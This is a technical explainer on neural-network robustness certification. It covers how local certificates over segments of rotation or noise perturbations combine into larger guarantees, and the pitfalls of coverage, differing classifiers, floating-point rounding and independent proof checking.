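# Composing local robustness certificates into guarantees over larger input perturbations

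## Local robustness certificates and why large perturbations are divided

An image classifier takes an image, scores each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and their output can change when someone alters the image slightly, sometimes by less than a person would notice. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's output stays the same for every image in a stated set of altered images.

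Testing cannot replace such a proof. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a small digit classifier in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran a standard attack for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limits found an image that the network classified as a two.

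Robustness is easiest to prove for small sets of altered images, but people usually want guarantees for large ones. One way to get them is to divide the large set into pieces, prove robustness on each piece and combine the results.

### Margin and perturbation set

Write x for an image, c for its correct class and fᵢ(x) for the score of class i. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

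m(x) = f_c(x) − max over i ≠ c of fᵢ(x)

If the correct class scores 5.1 and the runner-up 3.8, the margin is 1.3. The answer is correct wherever the margin is positive. The perturbation set contains every altered version of x that the guarantee must cover, and the network is robust on it if the lowest margin in the set is above zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore treat certification as a minimisation problem in *SoK*, a survey of the field.

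Most of the literature takes the perturbation set to be a norm ball, which contains all images within some distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may increase or decrease by up to ε, independently of the others. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean distance between the two images may be at most ε. A perturbation path is a curve through the space of all images, traced by the altered image as one parameter, such as a rotation angle, varies over a range. With several parameters, such as horizontal and vertical shifts of up to four pixels each, the altered images fill a region with as many dimensions as there are parameters, usually far fewer than the number of pixels.

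The running example is the path of images produced by rotating one handwritten "3" from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images, by every angle from −30° to 30°. To compute a pixel of a rotated image, we rotate its coordinates back by the same angle, which gives a point between pixels of the original, and blend the four nearest values. The path contains uncountably many images, so nobody can check them one at a time, as Balunović, Baader and colleagues observe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019).

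A single norm ball large enough to contain the path would also contain far too many other images. Rotating the digit by 30° turns some pixels from white to black, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball around the upright digit needs a radius close to 1 to contain every image on the path. Li, Xie and Li point out that a perturbation of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. At that radius, the grey image lies in the ball around every "3" and every "8", and no classifier can label it as both.

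### What a local certificate asserts

A cell is one piece of a divided perturbation set, and a local certificate is a proof that the margin is positive everywhere in one cell. When the perturbation set is a path, each cell is a segment, such as all rotations between 4° and 5°.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a cell that contains a violation. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a violation. The problem is NP-complete for the usual networks, and every known complete method needs exponential time in the worst case. Most methods therefore compute only a lower bound on the lowest margin in the cell. If the bound is positive, the cell is certified. The bound gap is the difference between the true lowest margin and this bound. Suppose the lowest margin in a cell is 0.4 and the method computes a bound of −0.2. The network is robust there,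 but the method can't certify the cell because the bound gap is 0.6.

### Four ways to obtain one

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. In a linear layer, a neuron takes a weighted sum, so its lower bound uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new ends. At the output, the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the largest upper bound on any other class's score is a lower bound on the margin. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. They also say the bounds are often loose on networks that were not trained with this method in mind.

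Linear relaxation replaces the two numbers with two linear functions. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, for example, the line 0.75(z + 1) stays on or above the function over that interval, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below it. The method works backwards from the margin, substituting such lines at each nonlinear step, until it has one linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the cell. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute exactly. These bounds are much tighter than intervals because the linear functions preserve part of the dependence between neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presents this method as a general framework, CROWN, that also covers activations other than ReLU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026),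 a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues on CROWN's descendant α,β-CROWN, compares the running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

A Lipschitz constant L bounds how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin at x is 2 and its Lipschitz constant is 4, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5, so the ball of that radius around x is certified. For a ReLU network, the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices is a valid constant for the vector of scores. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the vector of scores. The product describes a worst case in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can, all in the same direction, which rarely happens. Li, Xie and Li report that the resulting guarantee is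 usually trivial on ordinary networks, though training that keeps the constant small can make it useful.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy, and answers with the class that wins the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same at every ℓ2 distance below

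R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here R is the certified radius and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel. pA is a lower bound on the probability that the network returns the winning class for a noisy copy, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16 when pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, and falls to about 0.64 when the vote is closer, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

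The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so smoothing could be applied to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the other approaches could not. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, not the network underneath it. Nobody can compute a neural network's vote probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%.

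### Why one certificate over a large set tends to fail

In the running example, interval bounds have to cover every rotation from −30° to 30°. Each pixel in the area swept by the strokes of the "3" is covered by a stroke at some angles and not at others, so its interval runs from nearly black to nearly white. The product of these intervals is a box, and a certificate for the box has to cover every image inside it. One of these images has all the swept pixels bright at once, forming a smear in which the "3" is hard to make out. Another has them all dark, so most of the digit is missing. No rotation produces either image. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of certification for text recognition, similarly reports that for large rotation ranges the pixel intervals become so wide that they lose most of the information in the original image.

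In a two-pixel example, a bright dot moves from one pixel to its neighbour as a parameter t goes from 0 to 1, so the first pixel has brightness 1 − t and the second has brightness t. The margin is the sum of the two brightnesses minus 0.5, which is 0.5 for every t because the sum is always 1. Interval bounds over the whole range of t treat the pixels as independent, so they allow both to be 0 and give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. If the range is divided into thirds, the first pixel is at least 2/3 and the second at least 0 in the first third, both are at least 1/3 in the middle third, and the bounds from the first third are swapped in the last. The lower bound on the margin is then 1/6 in each third, which is positive, so all three segments pass.

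Linear bounds in t would have solved the toy case without dividing the range, because the two slopes cancel. Real pixel values, however, follow curves with bends and kinks as the angle changes, and *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes geometric perturbations as intrinsically much harder to verify than norm balls for this reason. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) plots one of the nonlinear functions that arise in rotation over a range of only 2°, and even there a single pair of lines fits it very loosely. Dividing the range into five parts makes the fit much tighter.

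Bounding the network's output loosens the result further. A wider cell gives the neurons wider input intervals, and for a ReLU that can be either on or off, a wider interval leaves a larger gap between the upper linear bound and the function. This looseness carries into the next layer, which adds more. Li, Xie and Li concluded that the accumulated looseness leaves linear relaxation with no useful guarantee in networks of more than about ten layers. That looks too strong for small cells, because Balunović and colleagues certified 82.2% of images on an 18-layer network for rotations between −2° and 2°. However, they had trained the network to suit such bounds, and its ordinary accuracy was only 40.2%.

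### Dividing the range

In the toy case, a verifier can divide the interval from −30° to 30° into, say, sixty one-degree segments and compute a separate bound for each. Within one degree most pixels change little, so the boxes or linear bounds fit closely and fewer neurons remain undecided. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) divides the parameter range into K intervals and certifies each independently; if all succeed, the certificate holds for the whole range. The combined certificate is valid provided that the segments cover every angle and each local certificate concerns the same network and the same answer.

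Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, compared the main tools for rotations and similar transformations and found that all of them divide the parameter interval and verify each part. They call finer division a very effective way to gain precision. They also note that tools with fast but loose bounds rely heavily on division, while those with tighter, slower bounds use it sparingly.

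Each cell requires its own verification run, so the computation can become impractical. *STR-Cert* reports that Singh and colleagues certified one MNIST digit for rotations from −45° to 65° by cutting the angle range into roughly 300 segments and the pixel box of each segment into roughly 300 parts, which makes about 90,000 cells for a single image. When the *STR-Cert* team tried to certify rotations for their own, larger text-recognition models, they could not certify one sample in reasonable time, and they estimated that a finer division could take weeks per sample. The number of cells needed for a range depends on the size of the margin and the tightness of the bounds.

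Suppose fifty-nine of the sixty segments pass and the one from 17° to 18° does not. The network may still read the digit correctly at every angle in that segment, because an incomplete method fails when the segment contains a violation or when the bound gap exceeds the true lowest margin.

An experiment by Balunović and colleagues shows how often certification can fail even when the network is robust. They took MNIST digits that their network classified correctly and tried to certify each for rotations from −30° to 30°, once with interval bounds on the pixels and once with their own linear bounds, dividing the range the same way both times. The interval bounds certified 7.1% of the images and the linear bounds 87.8%, so the interval method failed on at least 80.7% of the images although the network was provably robust on them. An attack that tried 100 random rotations of each image found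 no misclassifications. For the 12.2% of images that the linear bounds left uncertified, this attack is the experiment's only evidence of robustness, and it cannot rule out an error at an angle it didn't try.

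## The conditions under which local certificates combine

The rule for combining local certificates is simple, but each of its premises needs checking. In the running example, all sixty certificates could be correct and the guarantee for the whole range could still be false.

### The rule and its proof

Let F(z) be the class that a classifier F returns for an image z, and let S be the perturbation set. Suppose the cells C₁, …, C_K cover S, so that every image in S lies in at least one of them. If each cell has a certificate proving that F(z) = c for every image z in it, with the same F and c for all cells, then F(z) = c for every image z in S.

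This holds because the cells cover S, so every image z in S lies in some cell C_k. The certificate for C_k applies to every image in that cell, so F(z) = c.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove the rule for any collection of regions, finite or infinite. They add that a certificate for a region also holds on every part of it. Cells may therefore overlap or extend beyond S. The certificates may come from different methods, so a verifier can use interval bounds where they suffice and a slower linear relaxation elsewhere.

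To cover a perturbation path, it is enough to cover its parameter range. Every image on the rotation path comes from an angle between −30° and 30°, so segments that together contain all these angles cover all the images.

The rule extends to lower bounds on the margin. If the bounds in three cells are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, the margin is at least 0.3 on the whole set. As long as the cells stay inside S, the combined bound's gap is no larger than the gap in the cell with the lowest bound, so combining adds no looseness. Certificates from randomized smoothing differ in that each has a small probability of error, so a combined certificate has to divide one error allowance among them.

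### Networks that output a number

When a network outputs a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a class, the verifier computes an interval for each cell that contains every output the network can produce there. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* takes as the certified range the smallest interval containing all the cells' intervals. If three segments give [1.8, 2.3], [2.1, 2.6] and [1.9, 2.2], the output stays between 1.8 and 2.6 on the whole path. As before, this holds because any image on the path lies in some segment, and its output lies in that segment's interval.

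Such a range is good enough if every value in it is within the allowed tolerance of the correct value. With a tolerance of 0.5, the range in the example passes if the correct value is 2.2. If the correct value is 2.0, the range fails because it includes 2.6, and the verifier would have to tighten the bound on the second segment, which produced that value.

### Coverage

Testing many points in a region does not prove that a property holds throughout it. Uddin and colleagues show this for small networks edited to remove a skill, which counts as removed if one output stays at or below zero throughout a region of inputs. They tested one edited network on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, and the skill appeared to be gone every time. A solver then found an input where the skill remained, because the output rose above zero in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points 0.002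 apart.

They also prove that a network like this exists for every finite set of test points. The first coordinates of the test points leave some interval free, from c − w to c + w. Three ReLU neurons can produce a function that is zero outside this interval and rises to a peak at c. Subtracting half the peak's height from the output makes it negative at every test point and positive in the middle of the interval. Since w can be as small as we like, the failing region can take up an arbitrarily small share of the input space. The result also applies to testers who use a fixed rule to choose each point based on earlier answers. It does not apply to random testing or to methods that analyse the network's weights.

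The tent is artificial, but ordinary training can produce similar failures. The same team trained 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five and searched them for edits that passed testing but still failed somewhere. They found three, all in networks with four or five inputs. The failing regions filled less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

A grid can support a proof only together with a limit on how far the margin can change between neighbouring points.

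Cells can also leave gaps. If one segment contains the angles from 4° up to but not including 5°, and the next contains the angles above 5° up to 6°, neither contains 5°. Even if the margin is positive on both sides, it can be zero at 5°, in which case two classes tie. It cannot be negative there because it is continuous. Segments that include both endpoints avoid the problem.

Rounding can leave a gap even when the segments would cover the whole range in exact arithmetic. A program that starts at 0 and adds 0.1 ten times in double precision gets 0.9999999999999999. If its last segment ends there, a range that runs to 1 is not fully covered. The simplest fix is to store each boundary once, use the stored number for the segments on both sides, and set the two outer boundaries directly to the ends of the range.

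### The same answer in every cell

Some certificates prove only that the class stays constant within a cell, not which class it is. Smoothing certificates, for example, guarantee that the class throughout a ball is the same as at its centre.

Suppose we divide the rotation range into two cells, one from −30° up to but not including 0° and the other from 0° to 30°. The network returns "3" throughout the first and "8" throughout the second. At 0° the two scores are tied, and the tie goes to "8". Both certificates are true because the class is constant in each cell, but the class changes at 0° even though the cells cover the whole range.

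One remedy is to run the network on one image from each cell and compare the predicted class with the required class. Sixty segments require sixty ordinary evaluations, which take much less compute than the verification.

The other remedy is to use cells that overlap. If the class is constant within each of two cells and the cells share an image, both must have that image's class. When each of the sixty segments shares an endpoint with the next, all sixty therefore have the same class, and a single check against the correct class is enough. Certified balls around different images combine in the same way if they overlap.

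Finitely many closed segments that cover a path always link up like this. If they fell into two groups with no image in common, they would split the path into two separate closed parts, which is impossible because the path is connected. Including the shared edges in the segments therefore ensures that the whole path is covered and that the predicted class is constant along it.

### The same classifier in every cell

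In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ is part of the classifier, so two values of σ define two voting classifiers, which can disagree about the same image. As long as σ is fixed, all certificates are for the same classifier and the rule applies.

A fixed σ does not suit every image equally well. More noise would give a larger certified radius for images far from any other class, but the same noise can cause errors for images close to a boundary. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore chose σ separately for each image. Their method estimates the certified radius from noisy samples and adjusts σ step by step to increase that radius. It does not require retraining the networks. Compared with the best fixed-noise method, it raised the share of images certified at radii below 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs,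 and by 2.8% on ImageNet.

The usual certificate is not valid for a classifier that chooses σ separately for each image. Suppose each image is a single number, and the underlying network returns "8" for numbers between 0.9 and 1.1 and "3" for all others. At the image 0, with σ = 1, about 95% of the noisy copies give "3", and the formula for the certified radius yields 1.66. The image 1 lies well inside that radius, but if the method assigns it σ = 0.1, about 68% of its noisy copies fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and the vote returns "8". The certificate at 0 is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 1 everywhere, but this classifier uses a different σ at 1.

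Alfarra and colleagues repair this with a memory. The system stores each image it has classified, together with the answer and the certified region, and compares every new image with the stored ones:

- If the new region overlaps a stored region with the same answer, there is no conflict.
- If the new image lies inside a stored region with a different answer, the system gives it the stored answer and shrinks its region to the part inside the stored one.
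- If the new image lies outside the stored region but the two regions overlap and their answers differ, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

Regions with different answers then cannot overlap, so the certificates are consistent by construction. However, the answers depend on the order in which images arrive. In the example, if image 0 arrives first, the system stores its region and must later return "3" for image 1. If image 1 arrives first, the system returns "8" for it with a radius of about 0.05, and the region around image 0 must shrink to a radius of about 0.95. Two copies of the same system with different histories can return different answers for the same image, so certificates from one copy do not combine with certificates from the other.

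In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two images with different predictions and overlapping certified regions, so the memory never had to change anything. This is only weak evidence that the repair is unnecessary, because test images usually lie much further apart than their certified radii, while an attacker, or a verifier working along a rotation path, uses images that lie close together.

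Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, took another approach and asked how much σ may vary if a certificate is to hold without a memory. They considered the worst possible underlying network, given only the vote share pA at the image in question. Let σ₀ be the noise level at that image, σ₁ a smaller level at a neighbour, and N the number of pixel values. They proved that no certificate can include the neighbour if

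σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − pA)/N))

For a CIFAR-10 image, N is 3,072. With pA = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 0.951, and a sharper version of the theorem gives 0.953. The certificate therefore cannot cover a neighbour whose noise level is 5% lower, however close it is. On ImageNet, the limit is 0.994.

The limit is this strict because random noise in many dimensions has a nearly fixed length. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the length of the noise vector is about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the typical vector by about 1.4. A network could therefore separate the two noise levels by length, returning one class for the longer vectors and another for the shorter ones.

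Certificates remain possible if σ changes slowly enough from image to image. The certifier then has to compute the noise level of every neighbour within the radius and stop at the nearest one that it cannot certify. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that this design removes the dependence on order but certifies hardly more than a fixed σ does.

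### The same perturbation in every cell

A certificate covers only the images in its cell, and the rotation path contains only rotated images. Slightly changing one pixel of a rotated "3" usually produces an image off the path, so a certificate for pure rotation gives no guarantee for rotation combined with pixel noise. If the perturbation set includes noise of up to ε per pixel, each cell has to include every rotated image in its segment and every image that differs from one of them by at most ε per pixel.

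Certificates for two separate transformations do not combine into a certificate for both at once. Suppose a verifier certifies all rotations from −30° to 30° at the original size, and all changes of size from 90% to 110% without rotation. In a diagram with angle on one axis and size on the other, the two certificates cover a cross. A rotation by 20° at 95% of the original size is in the rectangle of combined changes but not on the cross. To cover the whole rectangle, the verifier has to divide it into cells and certify each one.

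The order of operations also matters. Rotating and resizing an image in separate steps interpolates it twice, blending neighbouring pixel values each time. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* instead combines the coordinate movements first and then interpolates once. The two procedures produce different images, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

For the same reason, rotating an image by 15° twice is not the same as rotating it by 30° once. A row of pixels with brightnesses 0, 1, 0, 0 shows the effect. Shifting the row right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Both results are centred on the same pixel, but the two half-pixel shifts blur the row.

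*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) classifies transformations by whether they are resolvable, meaning that applying the transformation twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because blurring a blurred image amounts to one stronger blur, but rotation with interpolation is not.

A verifier cannot extend a rotation guarantee by starting again from an already rotated image. Suppose it has certified the rotations of an upright "3" up to 15°, and then certifies all further rotations of the 15° image by up to 15°. The second certificate covers images that the program has rotated twice. Apart from the starting image, these generally differ from the images produced by rotating the upright digit once by 15° to 30°, so the original guarantee still ends at 15°. To extend it, the verifier has to compute the images at larger angles directly from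 the upright digit.

### The same arithmetic

Most certificates apply to an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, with rounding downwards, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

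Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image to just short of the point where MIPVerify no longer certified the network as robust around it, so the lowest margin in the cell was barely above zero. They then found an image in the cell with nearly the lowest margin and changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network misclassified it. They did this for five implementations of the same network, each with different rounding errors.

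This attack works only when the margin is close to zero, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a malicious designer can cause failures of any size. They added neurons that compute sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and used the result to switch on hidden behaviour. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another, sensitive to the order of additions, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten.

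All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tried on these networks missed the switch that depended on precision. All ten also missed a switch that only a few orders of addition can trigger, although none of the eight environments in the experiment used such an order. Interval bounds remain valid for the running program if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. On hardware where the order can vary from run to run, a verifier would have to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

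It may be hard even to find out what the running program does. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough implementation detail. The few studies that verify the program itself usually write the network in C and analyse that code.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and computes in exact arithmetic. For three networks that nobody had tampered with, Murray searched for an image that would refute a certificate at the usual radii and found none. The false certificates he did find for these networks had radii of about 0.000002 or less, too small to matter in practice.

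Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10.

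A certificate also holds for the running program if it leaves enough room for rounding error. For a ball of radius ε, Murray's version of the Lipschitz check requires the margin at the centre to exceed L·ε + D instead of L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and D bounds how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the ball. This check rejected every certificate that his search had refuted. Uddin and colleagues use a fixed allowance instead. They prove the main certificates for their smallest network with 10⁻⁹ to spare, and rounding moves their networks' outputs by only about 10⁻¹³.

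Every cell in a combined certificate needs this margin, so if even one cell has a tiny positive bound, the whole guarantee may not apply to the running program. Certificates for the running program must also assume the same hardware, precision and batch size. For example, a proof for images processed one at a time doesn't combine with a proof for images processed in batches of ten.

### Proof trees and independent checking

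Verifiers are complicated programs, and one with a bug might skip a cell and still report that it has certified them all. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the image, but a report of no violations ordinarily comes with nothing the user can check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adds proof production to Marabou, a verifier that checks whether any input within given bounds can produce an output within given bounds. The output bounds describe an error, so the network is safe if no such input exists. Marabou first treats the problem as a set of linear equations and bounds. If that does not settle it, Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case. Marabou splits further where necessary,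 producing a tree of cases that it now saves as a proof. Each leaf holds a short argument that its case is impossible.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs. The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the output of the first, and its own output is the output of the network. The question is whether that output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

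- If the first ReLU's input is at most zero, then x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- If the first ReLU's input is at least zero and the second's is at most zero, the network outputs 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both inputs are at least zero, the second ReLU receives −2x₁ + 2x₂. This is at most −2, so it cannot be at least zero.

A leaf usually involves many equations, and the proof stores a multiplier for each one. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation that contradicts the bounds. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and bounds have no common solution. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*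 (2025) proves that the time to check them in exact fractions grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in the equations and the length of the fractions.

The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover everything. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents Imarabou, a program that checks at every split that the two branches are the two cases of the same ReLU. The ReLU's input is always either at least zero or at most zero, so the two cases cover the branch above them and share their edge at zero. Imarabou accepts the proof only if every split and every leaf passes, along with any intermediate bounds that Marabou derived. The rule for combining certificates then applies at each split, from the leaves up to the original question.

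The checker can contain errors. The first checker for Marabou used floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect its results. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and Desmartin and colleagues proved with a theorem prover that its test for leaves is correct. They also proved several properties of the rest of the program, including some about the splits, but have not yet proved that the whole program is correct. Imarabou is slower than the original checker.

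Isac and colleagues tested proof production in Marabou on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Recording the proof increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking it was usually much faster than the original verification. Proof size is a greater obstacle because it depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). In a later version of the verifier, proof production works with only some features (*Marabou 2.0*, 2024).

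Exact arithmetic in the checker removes rounding errors from the proof. However, the proof is still about the idealised network, so the running program needs the same allowance for rounding. The proof also assumes that the input bounds are correct. For a segment of rotations, these bounds are pixel intervals, and a separate argument must show that they contain every image in the segment.

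## Bounding the images on one segment of a geometric transformation

To show that a set of pixel bounds contains every image in a segment, a verifier has to start from the way the program computes a rotated image. If u and v are a pixel's coordinates measured from the centre, rotating them back by the angle θ gives the point

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ
v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ

Bilinear interpolation then blends the four pixels nearest to these inverse coordinates. The pixel in column m and row n gets the weight (1 − |u′ − m|)(1 − |v′ − n|), and the four weights add up to 1.

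Rotating the image by 5° gives the pixel ten columns to the right of the centre, in the same row, inverse coordinates of (9.96, −0.87). The pixel at (10, −1) gets a weight of 0.84, the one at (10, 0) gets 0.12, and the two in column 9 together get the remaining 0.04.

As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc, by about 0.17 pixels per degree at this distance from the centre. The brightness follows a smooth curve while the point stays among the same four pixels, with a kink where the point crosses into the next square of four. Verifiers cannot work with this curve directly, so they need simpler functions that stay below and above it throughout the segment.

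### Fitting and shifting a line

DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen and colleagues divide the method into three steps, described here for the lower line.

DeepG first samples some angles in the segment and computes the pixel's brightness at each. It then finds the line that is at or below every sample and as close to the samples as possible on average. This is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which DeepG solves with a commercial solver. The line may rise above the curve between two samples, so it is not yet a valid bound.

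The second step bounds how fast the residual (the brightness minus the line) can change with the angle. Suppose neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by at most 0.2 everywhere the example's point passes between 4° and 5°. The brightness can then change by at most 0.038 per degree. If the line has a slope of 0.01 per degree, the residual changes by less than 0.05 per degree, so 0.05 is a valid Lipschitz constant.

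In the third step, DeepG divides the segment into inner pieces and computes the residual at the midpoint of each. If the pieces are 0.5° wide, every angle is within 0.25° of a midpoint, so the residual can fall at most 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 below its value at that midpoint. If the residuals at the two midpoints are 0.006 and 0.002, the residual is at least 0.002 − 0.0125 = −0.0105 on the whole segment. Lowering the line by 0.0105 therefore makes it valid at every angle.

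The shift is larger than necessary if the curve never drops that far. To reduce it, DeepG repeatedly halves the piece with the lowest bound and stops when that piece is short enough for the remaining uncertainty to be below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001 and the same Lipschitz constant, the piece must be shorter than 0.04°. DeepG fits the upper line above the samples and shifts it upwards in the same way.

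The verifier then receives two lines for each pixel, all functions of the same angle θ. When it works backwards from the margin, it can substitute these lines for the pixels and obtain a bound that depends only on θ. Opposite slopes partly cancel, as in the moving-dot example.

### Inner pieces and outer segments

The inner pieces are used only to determine how far to shift a line. Adding more of them requires a few more brightness calculations per pixel, but the verifier still runs once for the segment. Dividing the rotation range into outer segments takes more computation, because each segment needs its own lines and its own verification run.

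Only the outer division can improve the fit of the line itself. Suppose a pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first half of a segment and darkens back to 0.2 in the second. The best lower line is flat at 0.2, which is 0.4 below the peak no matter how many inner pieces the verifier uses. If the verifier splits the segment at the peak, a sloping line fits each half exactly.

There is also a limit that better pixel bounds cannot remove. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that if one run of a linear relaxation certifies a set of images, the certificate also holds for every weighted average of those images. The average of a "3" rotated by −30° and the same "3" rotated by 30° looks like a double exposure. If the network assigns any such average to another class, no single run can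 certify the whole range of rotations, even if the network classifies every rotated digit correctly. Shorter segments avoid this problem because their images are so alike that averaging them changes little.

### Intervals for speed

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* introduced the Fast Geometric Verifier, which gains speed by using looser bounds. It encloses each pixel's value in an interval, then uses interval bound propagation to bound the network's outputs.

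For the pixel in the example and the angles from 4° to 5°, v′ lies between −0.87 and −0.70. The row below the centre therefore gets a weight between 0.70 and 0.87, and the centre row a weight between 0.13 and 0.30. The sideways movement is small enough to ignore here. If the original pixels in both rows have brightness 1, the rotated pixel also has brightness 1 at every angle. But interval arithmetic adds the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds separately, which gives a range from 0.83 to 1.17. In a segment a tenth as long, the range would be about a tenth as wide, so the method relies on very short segments.

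They are practical because the weights depend only on the angles and the image size, so the program computes the weights once for each segment and reuses them for every image. A graphics processor (GPU) can calculate the weights of all pixels in parallel. More than 99% of the weights are zero, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* stores only the nonzero ones. To bound a new image, the program multiplies the stored weights by the image's pixel values and adds up the products for each pixel.

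On an MNIST network trained for this verifier, the method certified 94.2% of the 10,000 test images for rotations from −30° to 30°, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. DeepG certified 86% of 100 images on a differently trained network and took 19 seconds per image, about 42,600 times as long. On CIFAR-10, for rotations up to 10° either way, the method certified 63.2% of images and DeepG 65%, and the method was 168 times faster. The same work also bounded the output of a network that steers a car. When the camera image could rotate by up to 2° either way, the certified steering range averaged 5.43°. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the range was 180°, too wide to guarantee anything about the steering.

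The results therefore depend heavily on how the network was trained. Cohen and colleagues later tested this on a CIFAR-10 network not trained for interval bounds. For rotations up to 10° either way, the Fast Geometric Verifier certified at most 23% of images, even with segments of 0.000002°, while linear pixel bounds certified 65% with segments of 1°.

### The transformation as network layers

In Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues instead wrote the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so that the input is the angle and these layers produce the rotated image. A verifier built for norm balls can then be used without changes, because its input is now an interval of angles.

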